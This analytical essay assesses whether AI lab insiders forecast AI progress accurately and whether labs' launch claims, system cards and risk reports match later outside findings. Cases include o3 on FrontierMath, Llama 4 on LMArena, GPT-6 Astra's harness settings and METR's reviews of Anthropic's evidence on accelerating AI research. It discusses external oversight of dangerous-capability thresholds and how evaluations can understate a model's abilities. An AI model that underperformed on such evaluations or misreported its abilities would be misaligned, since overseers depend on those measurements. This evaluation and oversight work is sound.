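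Self-selection is very likely at Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company that "built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity", and someone who expects AI to stall has little reason to join it. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, based on surveys that included 5,410 US adults in August 2024, found the public and AI experts far apart in their enthusiasm and predictions. Because this gap extends well beyond the frontier labs, Anthropic's shares and unreleased models can't fully explain it.

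Anthropic and its staff have a financial stake in these forecasts. According to its *Announcements* page, the company began presenting to prospective shareholders on November 10, less than four weeks after the survey came out, and by the end of the month Nolan was describing a public company worth $1 trillion. This is a reason to ask why Anthropic published the results when it did, but a weaker reason to distrust the answers. No single employee could move the share price by answering a survey in August, though people can convince themselves of things that would make them rich. Some answers were also awkward for the company, since most staff expect US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, against 4.2% now.

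None of this shows whether the staff are right. People who joined Anthropic because they expected rapid progress may have had good reasons to expect it.

### Whose forecasts have been more accurate?

Few studies score lab staff separately from other experts. The closest substitute is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which included subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). Participants predicted what AI would score on three benchmarks in mid-2025 and whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then. Across the four questions, the experts assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad gold, which AI achieved in July 2025, the experts gave a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

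Those two Olympiad forecasts earn Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95. The experts had the lower, and therefore better, score, but a forecast of 50% would have beaten both groups by a wide margin. The "experts" also included academics and others outside the labs, so the result is weak evidence about lab staff in particular.

A larger problem is that AI beat expectations on all four questions. Someone who answered 90% to every question about AI progress would have scored 0.01 on the Olympiad question without knowing anything about mathematics or AI. When progress is fast, habitual optimism is hard to distinguish from skill. To separate the two, researchers would need to include questions on which progress disappointed and check whether insiders had lowered their probabilities in advance.

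Insiders in ordinary businesses have had mixed results even when forecasting their own behaviour. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a paper on the US Bureau of Economic Analysis' website, uses a Census Bureau survey from 2023 to 2026 to compare how many firms said they would use AI with how many later did. Firms at first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and recently at about the expected rate. They knew their own plans throughout, so experience may partly explain the improved accuracy. Lab staff who make a forecast about 2030 can't learn from its accuracy in this way until then.

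Staff may also overestimate how much time AI already saves them. Lobentanzer (2026) reviewed evidence on AI agents and found that the productivity gains people expected before deployment differed systematically from the results afterwards. This matters for the survey because, as 박정환 notes, beliefs about time saved account for more of the gap in implied economic growth than any other factor. If staff do overestimate the time saved, their growth forecasts will be too high even if they are right about future models.

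### What private evidence was worth to one group of outsiders

The AI Futures Project, the small forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes dated probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, used to work at OpenAI, but the group has no regular access to the labs' private evidence. Its 2026 revisions therefore give an idea of how much public evidence can change an informed outsider's mind.

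For most of the year, the group focused on a milestone it calls the automated coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. The table gives the dates by which two of the authors thought there was a 50% chance it would exist.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
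| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasts in April mostly because of public evidence, especially METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* also mentions lab researchers they respect who kept saying, publicly and privately, that AI would automate AI research sooner than the group expected. They gave this some weight but not much, since many other researchers expected it later. They reasoned that if nobody at the labs thought an automated coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some did think so was some evidence for it.

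By August the group had a method that relied more directly on insiders. Let *u* be the uplift in coding, meaning how many times faster engineers write code with AI than without it. The method in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assumes that the gain, *u* − 1, keeps doubling at a steady rate until *u* is high enough for an automated coder. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months and an automated coder at an uplift of 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes

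log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months,

so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. (Kokotajlo's overall forecast was earlier because it also drew on other methods.)

Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a much earlier date. In seven months, employees' estimates of their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4, so the gain (uplift minus 1) grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Part of that growth came from one unusually strong model, and after correcting for it the group estimated a doubling time of about three and a half months. Starting from a gain of 3, the same calculation gives a little over nine months, which would put the automated coder around the start of 2027. In this simple model, using the employees' estimates makes the date about 16 months earlier.

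The group assumed that employees exaggerate, but pointed out that steady exaggeration would not change the doubling time. If employees always reported twice the true gain, the automated coder would arrive only one doubling, or three and a half months, later than forecast. The forecast would be badly wrong if the exaggeration grew over time, for example because each new model excited staff more than the last.

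In the autumn METR examined evidence from inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (roughly 2^0.8). In August even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

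By Tadepalli's formula for labour and compute, researchers with the same chips would have to get about 2.6 times as much done to speed up progress by a factor of 1.7.

The group then brought forward its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher, meaning an AI that a company would choose, on its own, over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish author, had given even odds that one would exist before 2029. On November 10 all the authors expected one in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress by much. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

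| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
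| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-times speed-up in November | February 2027, or later if the runs must also show a 1.2-times speed-up in May |

Most of these methods give dates in 2027 or 2028 even though they leave out the possibility that AI will speed up research further. The best argument for the new forecast is that it only requires the latest trend to continue.

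But the five methods in the table are less independent than they appear. METR's estimate, the reported uplift and the automation figures all describe Anthropic, so if the company is unusual or its records are misleading, several dates will be wrong together. METR's estimate is also very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, which the same conversion turns into 1.2 to 2.4 times from AI alone. At the low end, AI would be speeding up research by no more than the amount assumed for May in the group's last calculation, and there would be no recent acceleration to extrapolate.

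How much forecasters should revise their views after a result that their own model made almost impossible depends on how reliable the report of that result is. Here the starting probability that AI had really sped up progress by 1.7 times or more is the model's 4%. If, to use invented percentages, METR had a 50% chance of reporting such a figure when it was true and a 10% chance when it was false, the report should raise the probability only to 17%. If the chance of a false report was 2%, the probability rises to about 51%. The forecasters could fairly answer that they never fully believed the model that produced the 4%, but then it is odd to keep using it, as the February 2027 figure does by selecting the few runs that happened to match. They acknowledge that they published in a hurry, may have made errors and have reached no firm conclusion about why the model was wrong.

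The change shows how much one kind of private evidence can matter, whether or not the new date is right. Kokotajlo's even-odds date moved forward by at least a year in under three months, and the group names METR's report as the biggest reason. Outsiders could already see benchmark scores and try the released models, but they couldn't see how fast research was going inside the company.

The change also brought the group closer to the forecasts of the lab researchers it had discounted in April. This doesn't yet show that the researchers were right, because the predicted event hasn't happened.

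### Direction, speed and dates

A forecaster who is right about the direction of AI progress and only slightly overestimates its speed can still miss every deadline. If progress runs at 80% of the predicted pace, something due in four months arrives one month late, and something due in four years arrives a year late. Amodei's six-month forecast about code came true at Anthropic about four months to a year late, so progress there was between a third and three-fifths as fast as he predicted.

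People who expected a lot from AI have done well at predicting the direction of progress. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected too little, and Greenblatt underestimated progress in 2026. But the 6% chance he gave Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 still looks more accurate than even odds. Insiders haven't always predicted more than happened, as OpenAI's forecast of "very small discoveries" showed.

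The AI Futures Project tracks how fast events are moving compared with its *AI 2027* scenario. In April it judged that they were moving about 65% as fast as the scenario, and in August 70% to 90% as fast. In November it calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The earlier figures covered the scenario's predictions more broadly, but the November figure covers only that speed-up, so it doesn't show that the rest of the scenario is ahead of schedule.

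Insiders have not yet shown that they predict dates better than outsiders, mainly because so few of the dates they predicted have arrived. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will be hard to grade even then, because it depends on which workforce a lab would prefer if forced to choose, and no lab will actually have to. People could also argue over the forecast's condition about a deliberate slowdown, though Anthropic's delay to its next pre-training run would excuse very little of a one-year miss.

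## Do launch claims and system cards match what is found later?

Outsiders can check a launch claim much sooner than a forecast, because the model already exists and often goes on sale within weeks. Labs' announced scores usually come from real measurements, but labs choose the model version, the computing power and the surrounding software, and those choices can more than double a score. Claims about danger are harder to check, since much of the evidence stays inside the lab.

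### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, then unreleased, could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours and sometimes days. Epoch AI, the research institute that created the test, ran the released model in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%, as Crouse reported in *OpenAI's o3* (2025).

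Epoch AI suggests possible reasons in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. OpenAI may have spent more computing power on each question or used a better scaffold, the software that lets a model run code and work through a problem in steps. The two may also have used different sets of problems, 180 for OpenAI and 290 for Epoch.

The gap between 25% of 180 problems (45) and 10% of 290 (29) is too large for luck to be a plausible explanation. The choice of problems probably doesn't fully explain it either. If Epoch kept all 180 problems when it enlarged the set, except for up to ten that it made public, a model that had solved 45 of them would still solve at least 35 of the 290, or 12%, even if it failed every new problem.

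The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate series of reasoning tests, found that the released o3 did significantly worse than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. OpenAI had said in December that it was using aggressive computing settings, so the 25% wasn't false, but it was a poor guide to the performance customers got in April.

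Epoch's figure had weaknesses too. Its earlier tests may have understated some models' abilities, because models were increasingly reaching the limit on how much text they could use per problem. Epoch raised that limit tenfold in November 2025. Both o3 scores also date from before Epoch corrected the problem set. Epoch originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, according to *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. By the time it released a new version in June 2026, it had found errors in 42% of them and had corrected or removed 147 of 350, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

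OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of it. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this. It asked before presenting the test in November 2024, but OpenAI gave permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. Epoch acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many problem contributors hadn't known the details.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

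On the website LMArena, people compare two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. In its April 2025 launch announcement for Llama 4 Maverick, reproduced by Willison, Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version".

That version was not the one Meta released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta had customised the tested version to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. Llama 4's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added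 it.

Meta had also tested many variants privately on the site before the launch, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 of them. The paper found that a few companies could do this and retract the scores they didn't like. Keeping only the best scores inflates results even if nobody customises anything. If all 27 variants were equally good and each measured rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. A company could avoid this by releasing the variant it picked and getting a fresh rating for it.

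In 2025, Meta denied inflating its benchmark scores. Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

Google has also publicised a result from one model and sold a different one. Epoch notes in *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* that the version of Deep Think available to customers was not the one that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google did describe the public model as a "variation" of the gold-medal one, which gave customers some warning.

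### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as the world's most intelligent model. One of the best scores in the launch announcement was 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and goal for itself. The ARC Prize Foundation confirmed that score but also measured a much lower one. The results below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

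| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

A harness is much the same as a scaffold. With the standard harness, Astra has to choose which notes to keep as it plays. With OpenAI's settings, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations.

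Turning these settings on raised the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex use them anyway. That is a good argument for using them to measure what OpenAI's products can do, but comparing companies requires the same conditions for everyone. OpenAI's launch table lists 99.9% for Astra next to 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and only Astra's figure has a footnote about OpenAI's own harness. If Opus 5 got its score on the standard harness, the fair comparison is 62.7% for Astra against 30.2% for Opus 5, which still puts Astra far ahead.

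OpenAI kept editing the table after it went online. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. Astra's score on an internal test of hallucination (making things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The score OpenAI listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the hardest part of FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78% within hours and was 83% the next day. OpenAI's page later listed 87.8% again.

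The FrontierMath changes look smaller when counted in problems. That part of the test has 41 private problems, so the four percentages correspond to 36, 32, 34 and 36 correct answers. Outsiders can't do this conversion for the hallucination test because, as Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini, the system card doesn't give the number of test items. If there were 200, the two rates would mean about eight errors and four, a difference that could easily be chance. With 5,000 items, they would mean 210 and 100, and something about the test or the model must have changed.

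Reuel and Hardy suspect that labs rerun tests under different conditions until they get better numbers. OpenAI replied that most scores vary by a few percentage points between runs and that it had corrected the figures to reflect the available models. Some edits fit that explanation. Two Claude models' scores rose on a medical test. OpenAI briefly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cyber test, then restored the lower figure because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said late changes are common but labs should explain what they changed.

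The launch table also contains evidence against OpenAI's headline. On the Intelligence Index, which the independent company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, Astra scored 61.2, behind Opus 5 at 63.1 and Fable 5.1 at 65.7. Another index might rank the models differently, but a reader who looked only at the opening paragraph would not know that Astra trailed on this one. Anthropic also makes choices that can affect its reported results. According to OpenAI's footnotes, Anthropic had changed the tasks and grading of a computer-use test in Fable 5.1's system card, so OpenAI used Claude results from the official settings instead.

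### Warnings that a danger level is near

Labs have also used system cards and blog posts to warn that their models were close to a dangerous level of ability. OpenAI calls its two main levels High and Critical. In biology, High means a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. In cyber attacks, High means a model could use previously unknown flaws to break into well-defended systems remotely, or give real help with complex intrusions. Critical in cyber attacks means a model could find and exploit such flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on them from a general instruction. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own scales.

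| Warning | Date | When the lab treated the level as reached |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: models "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats | February 2025 | July 2025 (ChatGPT agent) |
| Anthropic: substantial probability that the next model would need stronger safeguards, after tests on biological and similar weapons | February 2025 | May 2025 (Claude Opus 4) |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini could reach a critical cyber level in the "next few months" | Spring 2025 | Not by November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
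| OpenAI: each new model could reach High in cyber | December 10, 2025 | February 2026 |
| OpenAI: cannot rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra | August 7, 2026 | September 1, 2026 |

OpenAI repeated its biological warning in the system card for o3 in April 2025. In June it outlined the safeguards it was preparing, and in July it treated ChatGPT agent as High capability.

OpenAI supported its first cyber warning with a reason that outsiders could check. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), it reported that its models' score on hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI also said that newer models could work longer on their own, which makes brute-force attacks easier.

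The August 2026 warning was hardly a forecast, because OpenAI had just tested Astra. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after concluding that the model might be Critical, and more testing resolved that question within a month.

In four of the five cases, then, the lab announced within about five months of its warning that it was treating the level as reached. None of the warnings included a probability or a firm deadline. If each had meant a 70% chance of such an announcement within six months, their average Brier score would be 0.17, better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. The executives' long-range forecasts have done worse so far, though most are still unresolved. The warnings most likely did better because each lab already had a model close to the threshold, so it was looking only one or two models ahead.

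This comparison still favors the labs, because they both issued the warnings and decided when they had come true. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic made a similar decision about Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that ability. A cautious lab will warn early and also declare a level reached early, which makes its warnings look accurate. When models are improving quickly, a warning that the next one may cross the line is also likely to prove right. Testing whether the warnings took much skill would require listing every level that labs later declared reached and counting how many they had warned about.

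OpenAI had firmer evidence for its decision about Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that experts watched the model find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combine them into working attacks. Astra had also scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, but some of those may have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra scored 39% on that test, against 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws.

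### Claims that a danger level has not been reached

Showing that a model can do something is much easier than showing that it can't. One working attack proves the ability, but a model may fail a test only because the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time. To support a claim of safety, a lab has to explain why its tests would have caught the danger and what result would have changed its conclusion.

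The reports that labs published in 2025 mostly did not explain how their test results supported their conclusions about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI gave o3 four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It described the first as close to saturation (too easy to tell strong models apart), and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its High capability threshold, without explaining how these results were consistent with that conclusion. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds for biological weapons but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant. The labs' conclusions may all have been correct, but readers could not tell from the published results.

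Labs can also underestimate a model unintentionally, because getting a model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation, takes work. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude 3.6 Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor, while METR had measured 0.51 for the older model. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

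Results also depend heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 15% of the time has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.85⁸) of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts. Someone planning an attack may need only one success. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research, then recalculated it for several attempts and got about 0.72.

Independent testers make similar mistakes. In July 2025, Epoch counted eight of the 48 hardest FrontierMath problems against xAI's Grok 4, mostly because network errors had prevented the model from answering.

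### The survey behind Anthropic's risk report

By early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could do AI research by itself. In its February risk report, a published argument about how dangerous its models were, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. It concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR examined the argument in March and April, with access to some unpublished evidence, and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion.

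The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 0.1% would both have chosen it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* treats this as a significant fault and recommends adding an option for less than 1% or letting people write any percentage.

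Five of the 16 employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five never gave a direct answer, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR also worried that people might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey, although the summaries it saw showed no sign of strong pressure.

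Asking only those five creates a bias even if everybody is honest. If one employee in ten misread the question, whichever answer they gave, about one of the 11 who chose "unlikely" would have meant something else. But Anthropic corrected only the mistakes that made the risk look higher.

The survey's wording may have pushed respondents the same way. Its title referred to "ASL 4", one of Anthropic's safety levels, and its first line described the survey as a main input for ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the framing and the small sample minor problems, and was more concerned that employees might misjudge AI's effect on their work, as programmers had in METR's own trial.

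METR also questioned what the survey was supposed to prove. It argued that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully replacing researchers, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. It also said Anthropic had assumed, without arguing for it, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. By then it had its own test results, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of science. Anthropic did not have that evidence from public use when it released the model.

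Anthropic said that the employees it followed up with had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It expected such judgements to become much more ambiguous. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the missing answer and to add the omitted word "modest" to the report's description of the improvements. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review but allowed its publication without redactions.

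### Did Mythos make Anthropic's staff four times as productive?

Two months after that risk report, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which included an estimate that the model made staff about four times as productive. Anthropic said it took the estimate seriously and that the figure matched its own experience. It also judged that AI was making its overall progress well under twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

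Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that these statements are hard to reconcile. The most straightforward reading of "four times" is that AI is worth as much to Anthropic as having all its technical staff work four times as fast. Redwood's formula for the effect on AI progress, if staff work *X* times as fast with the same chips, is

progress = ⅔ × *X*^0.55 + ⅓

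The first term represents better algorithms, which Redwood credits with about two thirds of AI progress. The rest comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't speed up. An *X* of 4 gives about 1.75 times the normal pace, and doubling the pace takes an *X* of about 5.3. Anthropic's statement implies that doubling it would take an *X* of about 40, but in the formula, an *X* of 40 gives more than five times the normal pace. Redwood considers any exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible. Even with an exponent of 0.3, an *X* of 40 would give about 2.4 times the normal pace.

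By productivity, Anthropic's staff may have meant how much longer the past week's work would have taken without AI. That number can be high even if the benefit is modest, because people use AI for many small jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that Mythos was worth about as much as having staff work 1.55 times as fast. If it had believed the fourfold figure on the straightforward reading, it would have moved its median date for an AI that automates coding from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

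Anthropic later called its staff's estimates somewhat high. It had other evidence for its safety argument, including interviews with the people responsible for the advances that led to Mythos, who attributed the gains to human research done without significant AI help. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were commercially sensitive research. It gave outside reviewers more information.

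Redwood also disputed a related argument in the card. Anthropic reasoned that if AI had sped up the development of Mythos, earlier models would have been responsible, so the speedup would not show that Mythos itself was a concern. Redwood countered that if weaker models could speed up research that much, a stronger one should speed it up more.

Redwood wanted Anthropic to publish the survey question, say how long people had spent answering it, and say how large its leaders believed the speed-up was. It suggested that it would be even better for an outside organisation to question staff at all the labs in the same way.

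## What happened when outsiders examined labs' private evidence?

In 2026 Anthropic let METR read an unpublished version of one of its risk reports, then gave METR eleven weeks to examine how fast Anthropic's research was progressing. This gave outsiders a rare chance to compare a lab's public statement with the private evidence behind it. Most of that evidence is still secret, so readers have to decide how much to trust METR's account of it.

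### The August risk report

Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July 2026. To meet the threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

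In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. METR thought it would have been more informative for Anthropic to describe the speed-up as about twofold.

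The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't false, but it left out how close that guess was to the threshold. In April the company had judged that AI was making its progress well under twice as fast, and a reader who compared the two statements had little reason to suspect that much had changed. An uncertain estimate just below two could easily mean a 40% chance that the true figure was above it, which few people would infer from "not yet". Anthropic also had a reason to prefer a number below two, since a higher one would have meant crossing its own threshold. But its private estimate was below two as well, and there is no sign that Anthropic lowered the figure for the public version, which differed in expressing less doubt.

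METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. It agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These judgements are compatible because the threshold measures how fast a lab is progressing, and a lab can progress quickly while its current models are still fairly safe. The review made the disagreement public about three months after the risk report came out, in the same week that Anthropic told prospective shareholders it might soon meet the threshold.

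### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's larger study, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration*, came out the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team at Anthropic was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff between August 12 and October 29, or roughly half a year of one person's work. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

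In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered, which included measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts of a future model's results. METR called this access unprecedented, but in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

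The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts in response to METR's two main estimates, a doubled pace of progress (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and an AI share of about 80%. Most of the METR staff involved supported the first estimate, which compares Anthropic's recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It applies only to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what a good result looks like. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger part when progress first sped up in late 2025.

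METR's staff found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. They also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Anthropic's researchers told METR about "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

METR listed reasons it might be wrong in either direction. The true acceleration could be higher if full automation is closer than it looks. It could be lower if causes other than AI matter more, or if progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

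### The internal capabilities index

The number at the centre of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI. An index of this kind gives every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assumes that the model's score on the benchmark will be about

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

where *k* describes how sharply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. A computer then finds the values of *C*, *D* and *k* that best fit all the known scores. Two models that took different tests can be compared as long as other models link the tests together.

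Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a *k* of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and one with 160 should score 73%. Models at 190 and 200 should score 98.2% and 99.3%, so the same ten-point improvement in capability raises the score by only about one percentage point, which a few faulty questions could hide. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way, and METR listed that among its doubts.

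METR compared how many points a year Anthropic gained before and after October 2025.

| What METR calculated | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range when METR varied its method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Mowshowitz reports that adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

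Readers can now roughly repeat the calculation, because Anthropic published AECI scores for many of its models a month after METR's study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scored 130 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) scored 140.5, a gain of 1.3 points a month. At that pace, Anthropic would have reached about 151 in October 2025. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 179.4, which is a gain of about 2.2 points a month from that projected score, or 1.7 times the old pace. Using the unreleased November model, which scored 186.3, the gain is 2.1 times the old pace.

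These results are fragile. Measured from Claude 3.6 Sonnet (October 2024, 132.9) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the old pace was already 1.9 points a month, and the two speed-ups fall to about 1.0 and 1.2. Including the unreleased model also overstates the recent pace, because the older models are dated by their release, and they had existed inside the company for a while before then. METR had much more data, but its estimates still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method.

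Any such ratio also assumes that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, which nobody can check directly. If a point near 180 is easier to gain than a point near 140 was, some of the acceleration comes from how the index is built.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, read it and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The AECI estimate alone doesn't establish this. If the uncertainty around 1.9 follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, METR's interval implies a little over a one-in-three chance that the true figure is above two. The policy also compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained earlier rate, while METR's baseline is a nineteen-month average, which could be slower. In favour of Cotra's conclusion, a doubling that Anthropic expects counts under the policy as well as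 one it has observed, and METR saw no sign that progress would slow. METR also based its overall judgement of "around twice" partly on evidence it could not publish.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's study without METR's agreement. METR reports that Anthropic left the study's highest-level conclusions alone but removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the study's findings depended on the redacted information. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

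| Subject | What the public got | What stayed secret |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | AECI estimates and their ranges | Key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress |
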